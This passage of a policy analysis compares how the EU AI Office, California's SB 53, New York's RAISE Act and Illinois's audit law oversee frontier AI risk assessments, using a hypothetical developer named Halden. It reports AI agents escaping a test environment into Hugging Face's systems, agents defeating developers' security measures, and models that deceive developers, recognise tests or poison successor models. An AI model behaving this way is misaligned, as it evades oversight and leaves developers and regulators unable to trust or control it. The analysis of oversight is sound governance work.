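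### When the AI Office may test a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may test a model to check whether the provider complies with the act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without having to request documents first.

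If Halden handed over its transcripts, the AI Office might see the marked-down refusals and conclude that the assessment was inadequate without testing the model. If Halden sent only the final scores, the AI Office would have grounds to test the model itself.

An investigation into systemic risk can begin with an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

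The panel's rules make it quite hard to send an alert, because a majority of members must vote for it, which means at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting once it has all the information it has asked for, and can fairly easily close the alert without acting. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. Only a third of members, or 20 people, need to support such a request, but the AI Office can refuse it. Members must have no job or contract with an AI provider that could compromise their independence.

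The AI Office doesn't have to wait for an alert from the panel, so the panel is mainly a safeguard for cases where the office has missed something or would prefer not to investigate. Even after an alert, the office can decide not to investigate.

### Measures and fines

*Article 93* contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that does not do so. Every request must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has also raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a request to withdraw the model has no such extra condition.

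The list omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does include Article 53, on documentation and similar duties of all providers, and Article 54, on the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. Suppose the AI Office tests Halden's model properly and finds it harmless. Halden's assessment was still inadequate, but there is no serious concern to justify demanding risk reduction, and the wording doesn't clearly let the Commission order a better assessment. The Commission could fine Halden for breaching Article 55, but that seems a heavy-handed way to get the assessment redone.

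The Commission may interpret its powers more broadly. The act's preamble (reproduced on Springlex, a website of EU legal texts) supports enforcing "the obligations" in general by asking companies to take measures. In practice, the AI Office would probably raise the matter in its talks with Halden, and most companies would rather repeat a test than argue over Article 93.

A provider can also offer a commitment to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make the commitment legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition cases in which a company promises to change its behavior and the Commission closes the case without finding a breach.

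Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Halden had a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be €600 million, about eleven days of revenue. The €15 million cap applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

The same maximum applies to four kinds of conduct: breaching the act, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to the model. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such lower tier. A single maximum removes an incentive to refuse access. With a 1% cap, Halden would risk at most €200 million by refusing to open its model, which might be worthwhile if a test would expose a breach that could bring a €600 million fine.

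The actual fine would usually be lower. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

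The Commission has no clear way to charge a company for each day it stalls. Uuk noted that both the act and the draft procedural rules mentioned periodic penalty payments, but neither said when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final rules did not specify this either.

### What the evaluators may see

The act gives little detail on how an evaluation works. It mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An implementing regulation sets out how to apply an existing law and cannot add new powers to it, which matters in the dispute with industry.

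Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while evaluators interact with it. It may also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and the provider must not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

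Employee-level access would be useful for testing Halden's model, because testers who used only the public version would get the same refusals that spoiled the company's own quiz. Uuk asked the Commission to say explicitly that evaluators could have a version without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention one, but developers' safety staff commonly work with such versions, so employee-level access would normally include one.

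The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the evaluators' work, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If Halden could read the evaluators' questions about toxins, it could train the model to refuse or fail just those questions.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, whether it has appointed them before, and what contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties disqualifies an expert, because the Commission only has to "take into account" each one. Experts must also declare their interests. Uuk thought the draft criteria were weak, noting that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for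 the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, but also proposed that the Commission accept people straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others can do the work. Uuk asked for a 12-month ban on experts joining a provider after testing its model, but the final rules do not stop them from doing so soon afterward.

If the Commission intends to fine a provider, the provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can see the Commission's file at this stage, with other companies' secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents, but only if they agree not to share them with the provider.

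When the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs both evidence of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the act. This is the closest the Commission comes to having a power to stop a release in advance.

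Several rules protect the secrets that this access would expose. *Article 78*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the act's confidentiality article, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and delete data they no longer need. The implementing regulation binds the outside experts to the same duties. A provider that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim document by document. If the Commission disagrees or sees an overriding interest in disclosure, it must warn the provider, which has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a decision that gives its reasons.

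### What the industry objects to

Two trade associations, BSA and CCIA Europe, sent the Commission detailed objections to the draft regulation in April 2026. BSA represents software companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Their greatest worry is theft of the weights. BSA (2026) argued that regulators contradict themselves when they tell developers to guard their weights closely and then force them to hand the weights to outsiders. Spies and criminals want the weights, and anyone who has them can retrain the model for another purpose. BSA also feared that governments with weaker legal protections would copy the demand. It proposed instead controlled API access with audit trails, joint testing, or secure computing environments in which the developer keeps custody.

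Uuk replies that evaluators who can only question a model will miss some of the risks the act is supposed to catch. The two positions are closer than they look, because the regulation mentions "access to model weights" but doesn't require the developer to send anyone a copy. Evaluators could work with the weights inside the developer's own secure environment. BSA's point about precedent is harder to answer, since the EU cannot control how another government uses its example. The group's objection to source code access comes too late, because the act already allows that access and the Commission only repeated this.

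The associations also objected to the logging rule. CCIA Europe (2026) pointed out that the act requires these providers to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that they rely on logs to do so. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation, the company might have no record of who had opened them. BSA added that without logs a company couldn't check that evaluators had used their access for the stated purpose. These are good objections, but the final rule allows the Commission to switch off logging only to the extent necessary, which leaves room for a compromise. For instance, a neutral party could keep the logs and show them to the developer only after the tests were over.

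CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) had already called the Code of Practice a "disproportionate burden". CCIA Europe made more specific complaints about the draft regulation. It thought 14 days was too short to answer preliminary findings and asked for at least four weeks, with up to two months for complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days. CCIA Europe also wanted providers to be able to object to an expert. The final text allows them to submit reasoned observations, but these can end an appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert is unqualified or not independent. BSA asked for an oral hearing before an independent officer, as in competition cases, but the regulation provides only for written replies.

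CCIA Europe also wanted testing to be a last resort. That fairly describes testing for compliance, since the AI Office must first ask for information, but Article 92 sets no such condition for testing to investigate a systemic risk.

The most serious legal dispute is over interim measures. CCIA Europe argued that the act gives the Commission no power to order them against general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create that power. It also complained that the draft gave the provider no right to be heard, and that such orders may be unworkable for open models that others have already downloaded. Uuk welcomed the power because a flaw in one model can spread quickly to every product built on it.

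The act's preamble weakens the complaint about the hearing, because it gives these providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement law, including the right to be heard. The Commission also already has some power to act, since Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model without evaluating the model first. An emergency order goes further than a request, and a provider whose release the Commission blocked would have a reasonable case in court.

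BSA objected that a provider often doesn't own the computers its model runs on, and that thousands of independent parties may host an open model. The final regulation leaves this practical objection unanswered, since it still refers to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model without limiting this to infrastructure the provider controls.

The AI Office is formally more constrained than the EPA's reviewers were, because it must state the purpose of each request and may collect only necessary data. Whether these rules restrain it in practice will depend on what it asks for and how often. Christoph doubted that it had enough staff to make excessive requests.

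### Set against the EPA's review

The table compares the AI Office with the EPA's review as it worked between 1984 and 2018.

| | EPA review | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Must it review every assessment? | Yes, every draft statement | No |
| Must it review before the decision? | Yes, during the comment period on the draft | No |
| Must it publish its verdict? | Yes | No |
| Can it demand the underlying evidence? | No, but it could consult its own specialists and visit the site | Yes, including the model itself |
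| Can it punish or block? | No, it could only refer the matter to the Council | The Commission can do both |

The AI Office is free not to review a model, because Articles 90 to 93 permit scrutiny without requiring it. The scientific panel "may" send an alert, the Commission "may" request documents, and the AI Office "may" evaluate a model. Signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a model report, in which they describe a model's systemic risks, but these articles don't require the office to give an opinion on it. A regulator with limited staff may be right to concentrate on the most worrying models. The EPA used to read everything, and by the end it gave most projects the same grade.

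These articles don't tie a review to a model's release either. The AI Office should often know that a release is coming, because providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It can use the time before release to talk with the provider. But if the talks are unfinished on the planned release date, the provider may release the model unless the Commission has grounds for an interim order.

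The largest difference is the lack of a published verdict. Uuk pointed out that the draft regulation had no provisions for publishing evaluation results and asked for summaries with the trade secrets removed. The final regulation doesn't require such summaries. The scientific panel may provide the nearest thing to a public verdict, because its secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would disclose confidential information or harm the EU's strategic interests. The rules do not make clear whether an alert counts as an opinion.

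Silence from the AI Office is therefore hard to interpret. When the EPA wrote "Lack of Objections", readers knew that someone had examined the project. If the AI Office takes no public action on a model, it may have tested the model thoroughly and found nothing wrong, obtained improvements in private, or never opened the report. Neither the public nor the businesses that build products on the model can tell which.

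Confidentiality has advantages. A developer may speak more frankly about a weak test if its admission won't appear in a newspaper. The AI Office also has less need to threaten developers with a bad public grade, because the Commission can fine them. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from judging the regulator. The EPA's letters on Keystone XL let the pipeline's opponents see whether the State Department had answered the criticism, and let an energy analyst argue that the EPA was asking for too much. Outsiders can't make either check if the AI Office keeps its findings confidential.

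The regulation does not prevent the AI Office from voluntarily publishing redacted summaries, but the Office could stop at any time, as the EPA did with its grades.

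## The case for developers assessing themselves in public: California and New York

California and New York require developers to publish their assessments but give officials very little say in judging their quality. This is almost the opposite of the EU's approach, where the AI Office can examine a model closely and tell the public nothing.

Lobbying helped to produce this arrangement, but there is also a serious argument for it.

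### Why rely on the developer

The argument for public self-assessment grew out of State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost regardless of how people used them. He wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence, and he convened a group of AI researchers and policy experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, built on that report, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

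The case for SB 53 starts from the fact that nobody has a settled way to measure the risks of a frontier model. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law might find a year later that the test no longer measured anything. Anthropic has had this trouble with its own tests, which stopped registering gains in ability. METR and Anthropic also disagreed over whether the models in the August risk report had crossed one of the company's warning thresholds, and an official with the power to reject that report would have had to pick a side without any agreed method. On this view, the state should first make companies show their evidence and decide later what to demand of it. The act includes a small version of this approach, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

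This is a good argument against fixed rules, but a weaker one against outside judges. If experts can't agree on what a good test looks like, there is little reason to trust the company's judgment either. And even without a settled science, METR could see that Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 was weak evidence.

Supporters also argue that developers know their models best. Their staff have worked with a model for months, including versions that nobody outside will ever see, while a government reviewer would start later and know less. The Legislature wrote in its findings that good policy can "leverage industry expertise". Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, liked that the bill required disclosure and did not prescribe technical methods. It also argued that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their safety disclosures to keep up with less careful rivals. This competition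 argument is a strong reason to prefer SB 53 to no law, but it does little to show that SB 53 is better than the EU's system, which also has the developer write the assessment.

Publishing risk assessments is supposed to draw the criticism that a regulator would otherwise provide. A state office has one set of reviewers, who may be busy, timid or friendly with the company. Once a system card is public, rival labs, academics and journalists can criticize it, and the company cannot lobby all of them. Mowshowitz, for example, questioned Anthropic's reasoning about its November model without special access.

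But the public sees less than a good critic needs. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, whereas METR reviewed the August report using internal data that no state law required Anthropic to share. Developers also don't have to reply to their critics, unlike the State Department, which had to do so over Keystone XL.

Finally, both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can be taken to court over a sentence in its system card, so its lawyers have a reason to check it. This probably discourages outright lies, but it may also discourage detail, because a vague claim is harder to disprove than a precise one. Halden takes a greater legal risk by writing that 12 out of 30 amateurs succeeded with its model's help than by writing that it considers the risk manageable.

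### What a California developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects:

- the use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them
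- its review of assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- the use of outside evaluators
- updates to the framework
- the security of unreleased model weights
- its response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The act requires the company to write about these subjects but sets no standards for them. The company chooses its own thresholds. It must explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could apparently comply by explaining that it uses none. The list mentions the "adequacy of mitigations", but the company reviews this itself.

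The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could therefore relax a threshold, release a model the same day and publish its justification a month later.

The transparency report, in contrast, is due by the time of release. It covers new models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones, and the developer explains in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. If Halden believed that its model only repeated what toxicology textbooks contain, it could reasonably treat the risk as outside the act. But a good assessment would have to establish whether the model merely repeats a textbook or helps an amateur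 follow it.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The act gives no official the right to request the full version. The Attorney General could probably get it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

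### What officials can do about a weak assessment

Under SB 53, Cal OES, California's emergency services office, cannot demand a full assessment, and it cannot test a model or require anyone else to test one. Nor can it reject a report or send it back for more work. It doesn't receive the assessments developers do for a release, because developers publish those on their own websites.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, lists two kinds of submission. These are reports of critical safety incidents from developers or the public, and periodic summaries of companies' assessments of the risk from using their own models internally. The Legislature required Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, so the office could lawfully file the summaries without reading them. A developer can also replace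 the default schedule for the summaries with another reasonable one by telling Cal OES in writing, without needing its approval.

Cal OES can write regulations only to recognize federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that follows the recognized rules satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only if a developer fails to publish or send in a "compliant document", makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. A summary with almost no content might not count as "compliant", but one that accurately describes a poor test probably would.

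If Halden's framework had promised its flawed quiz before every release, giving the quiz and publishing the score with its conclusion would have met both that promise and the publication requirements. The Attorney General could realistically argue only that the conclusion was misleading, and Halden could then invoke the good-faith exception. Someone would first have to discover that Halden had marked refusals as wrong answers, which the published summary might not mention.

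The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The European Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million. The act has no rule for counting violations, so an Attorney General might argue that a series of misleading statements amounts to several. The lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine, because a state official would be publicly accusing it of misleading people about a catastrophic risk.

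SB 53 also leaves an odd gap for smaller companies. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but its penalties apply only to large ones. A company with a powerful model and $400 million in revenue would break the law by lying about the model's catastrophic risk, but would owe no penalty under SB 53.

### Employees as a check

Officials cannot look inside a company, so much depends on its employees reporting problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a problem to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it, and may not punish them for doing so. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger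 to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. Anyone who reports a concern gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except those that accuse them personally.

An employee who claims retaliation in court needs to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a judge can block the retaliation while the case is pending.

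This is probably the most likely way for the state to learn the truth about Halden's quiz. But poor science is not in itself a violation, so it isn't enough for an employee to think that a test was badly designed. The employee would have to believe that the published conclusion was misleading or that the model was dangerous. The special protections also don't cover engineers without safety duties, though California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. These provisions don't protect outside evaluators or journalists' sources.

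### New York's version

New York took most of its law's text from California. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act by proposing a near copy of SB 53, and that legislators then won back a few stronger provisions. The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, which she signed on 27 March 2026, and its Assembly counterpart, *A. 9449*, share SB 53's ten framework subjects, transparency report, redaction rules and good-faith exception. The two states' laws differ mostly in how much the state can ask for.

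| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
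| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to add reporting duties | None | DIGIT, by regulation |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and the main owners, which for a private company means anyone who has held a stake of 5% or more at any time in the past five years. A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after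 a hearing. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and each pays a proportionate share of the scheme's running costs.

The act gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a statement, so this is not quite a license, though it looks a bit like one. None of the listed items concerns the safety of a model, although DIGIT may require further information on the form. The company's main contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the state, but it is less clear whether anyone has to answer them.

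DIGIT's power to write regulations could matter much more. DIGIT may adopt whatever rules it needs to put the act into effect, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks. A rule requiring developers to hand over full risk assessments would seem to fit that wording. A developer could reply that the legislature chose summaries on purpose and that an agency cannot undo that choice. DIGIT could reasonably defend such a rule, but the examples are modest and the act only lets DIGIT "consider" additional requirements. The section does not mention testing models or rejecting an assessment.

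The answers for New York are nearly the same as for California. DIGIT cannot test a model or reject a report. It also cannot currently demand the full assessment, but unlike Cal OES, it might be able to give itself that power.

New York has begun to prepare. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will bring cases under the act. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit is also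 responsible for laws on chatbots and suicidal users, on chatbot features that could harm children, and on intimate images made with AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### What the public does not see

Both states make the assessment for a release public but withhold most of what developers tell them about models in internal use. California exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and the internal-use summaries from its public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is sensible for a report about an unfixed weakness but less convincing for a summary that finds no problems.

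New York has a similar exemption, but it appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. The matching cross-reference in California's act is correct, so New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty without updating the exemption. Someone seeking the summaries could try to exploit the error, but a court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and the ordinary protection for trade secrets might apply anyway.

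Officials can share some of this material. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not extend this permission to the internal-use summaries. New York's DIGIT may share those as well, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This suits New York because DIGIT is already part of a financial regulator. Several states could then compare what the same company told each of them.

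From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both must be anonymized and aggregated. DIGIT's annual reports start a year later, and may also cover anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. Only a handful of companies come under these laws, so the reports will often have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous. California's reports don't have to mention the internal-use summaries.

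### The outside checks that lawmakers removed

Earlier versions of both laws gave outsiders more to do.

SB 1047 would have entitled California's Attorney General to see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill was vetoed, so neither provision became law. The July 2025 version of SB 53 still included a form of audit. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Wiener removed the audit requirement in September, shortly before the bill passed. Technology companies had long opposed mandatory audits as too burdensome.

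The removal was less serious than it can look. The auditor would not have begun checking compliance for several years, and could then have confirmed that Halden gave its quiz without assessing whether the quiz was any good. Still, an auditor with access to the company's records might have noticed the refusals.

The report by Newsom's expert group named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 repeat that sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations. People who cite the expert group in support of pure self-certification therefore overstate its position.

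New York gave up more than California did. An early draft of the RAISE Act provided for yearly audits, which its sponsors dropped before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The version that passed still let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The later rewrite removed all of these provisions.

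The rewrite also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the earlier duty covered known or suspected cases of critical harm "or increased risk thereof", including autonomous behavior by a model and failures of control. Under the final text, a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

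In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The older definition would very likely have covered this. Under the current definition in either state, if nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had used deception against the developer, and its lawyers could dispute that duty because the agents started in a testing environment. Incident reports are one of the few ways for a state to learn that a published assessment was too optimistic, so a narrow definition also weakens the check on assessments.

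Hochul defended the rewrite in the memorandum that accompanied the first signing, arguing that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk", which would have left companies unsure what the law prohibited until a court ruled. It doesn't explain why the Attorney General should lose the right to read an unredacted document, because that provision was already specific.

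Her other reason was uniformity. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes her praising a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed clearer expectations for firms that operate in several states. Developers do save by writing one framework for two states, and California's act likewise overrides new city and county rules on the subject. But uniformity is only a reason to match California, not evidence that California was right to remove the audits.

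Hochul also promised that developers would publish frameworks with "standardized criteria", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text standardizes the subjects that a framework covers, but each developer still sets its own criteria.

The bill's sponsors blame lobbying. According to the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, tech lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill the bill or weaken its safety requirements. The IAPP also reports that the changes followed industry pressure, and Route Fifty notes that the California law had changed significantly at the request of large AI developers. It is hard to know how much the lobbying shaped the final text and how much Hochul's own objections did, since both pushed in the same direction.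 The final text did broaden the law in one respect. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the earlier bill covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, while the final one follows California's definition, which has no such minimum.

### The sponsors' second thoughts

By the autumn of 2026 some of the people who made these laws no longer thought them sufficient.

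In September, Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks. His executive order that month mentioned AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures, and apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch", and told state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). At the start of December, he was planning another order to let agencies prepare to carry out new AI safety laws before the Legislature passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

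In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a successor with Assemblymember Jordan Wright at the end of October, before the original had taken effect. "We can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves", he said. The bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would bring in state-licensed examiners and cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they had released nothing to the public. These companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and report any significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours. DIGIT could limit the computing power they used for training, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

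None of this proves that self-certification has failed. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the incidents that alarmed Newsom and Gounardes might have happened under a stricter law too. Arguably, the original approach is even working as intended, since its supporters wanted to gather evidence first and tighten the rules later. But the source of that evidence is a problem. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what regulators and the public know about these risks still comes from what companies choose to disclose, or from employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers.

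## The case for independent auditors and evaluators

A government that doesn't trust developers to judge their own risk assessments, and would rather not judge them itself, can have a third party do it. Illinois will require this from 2028. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let outside evaluators into their offices or agreed to do so, although no law required it.

### Why a third party might judge better

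Independent evaluators specialize in this work. METR, for example, mainly studies what AI agents can do unsupervised and how well companies control them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could notice when one lab skips a test that the other runs.

An independent evaluator also has less commercial stake in a launch than the developer's staff, because it loses no sales when the launch is delayed. METR could publicly call the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 weak, whereas an Anthropic employee who thought so would have had to tell a manager or risk their job by saying it publicly.

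Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a third argument, which concerns confidential evidence. The company accepts that it should answer to the public for its decisions about risk, but some of the evidence would help malicious users, and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read all of it and publish a reasoned conclusion. If this works, it fills a gap in both of the other systems, because readers of a Californian transparency report see only summaries, and the AI Office can see almost everything but need not share its conclusions.

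Outside evaluators can also start earlier. Until recently they usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons for starting sooner. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by poisoning its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot test by questioning the model. And models sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently as a result.

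A regulator with the AI Office's powers could do most of this, but private evaluators already have the people and are already doing the work. They are also safe from the kind of memorandum that ended the EPA's grades, though a company can end a voluntary arrangement just as quickly.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it follows California and New York law, requiring a published framework, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that the new requirement is for large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes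 this as a move from transparency to verification.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to frontier developers above the revenue threshold that California and New York also use, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum penalties match New York's.

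The law firms describe what the auditor has to check differently, and the difference matters. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins both call it an audit of compliance, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit "of frontier AI models". A compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own promises required. A safety auditor would check whether the model is dangerous, or at least whether the developer had good grounds for thinking it was not.

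The compliance reading is probably the safer one. Under that reading, the Illinois audit has the same limit as the audit that Wiener removed from SB 53, and Halden's flawed quiz could pass it.

The audit could still do some good. According to *IL SB0315*, a summary on the legislation tracker LegiScan, the act has rules on auditor access, reporting, record-keeping and publishing the results. The publication rules will give readers some information from an outsider about a named company, which neither California nor New York provides.

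The auditor must be independent, but the developer does the hiring.

### External evaluators in the EU

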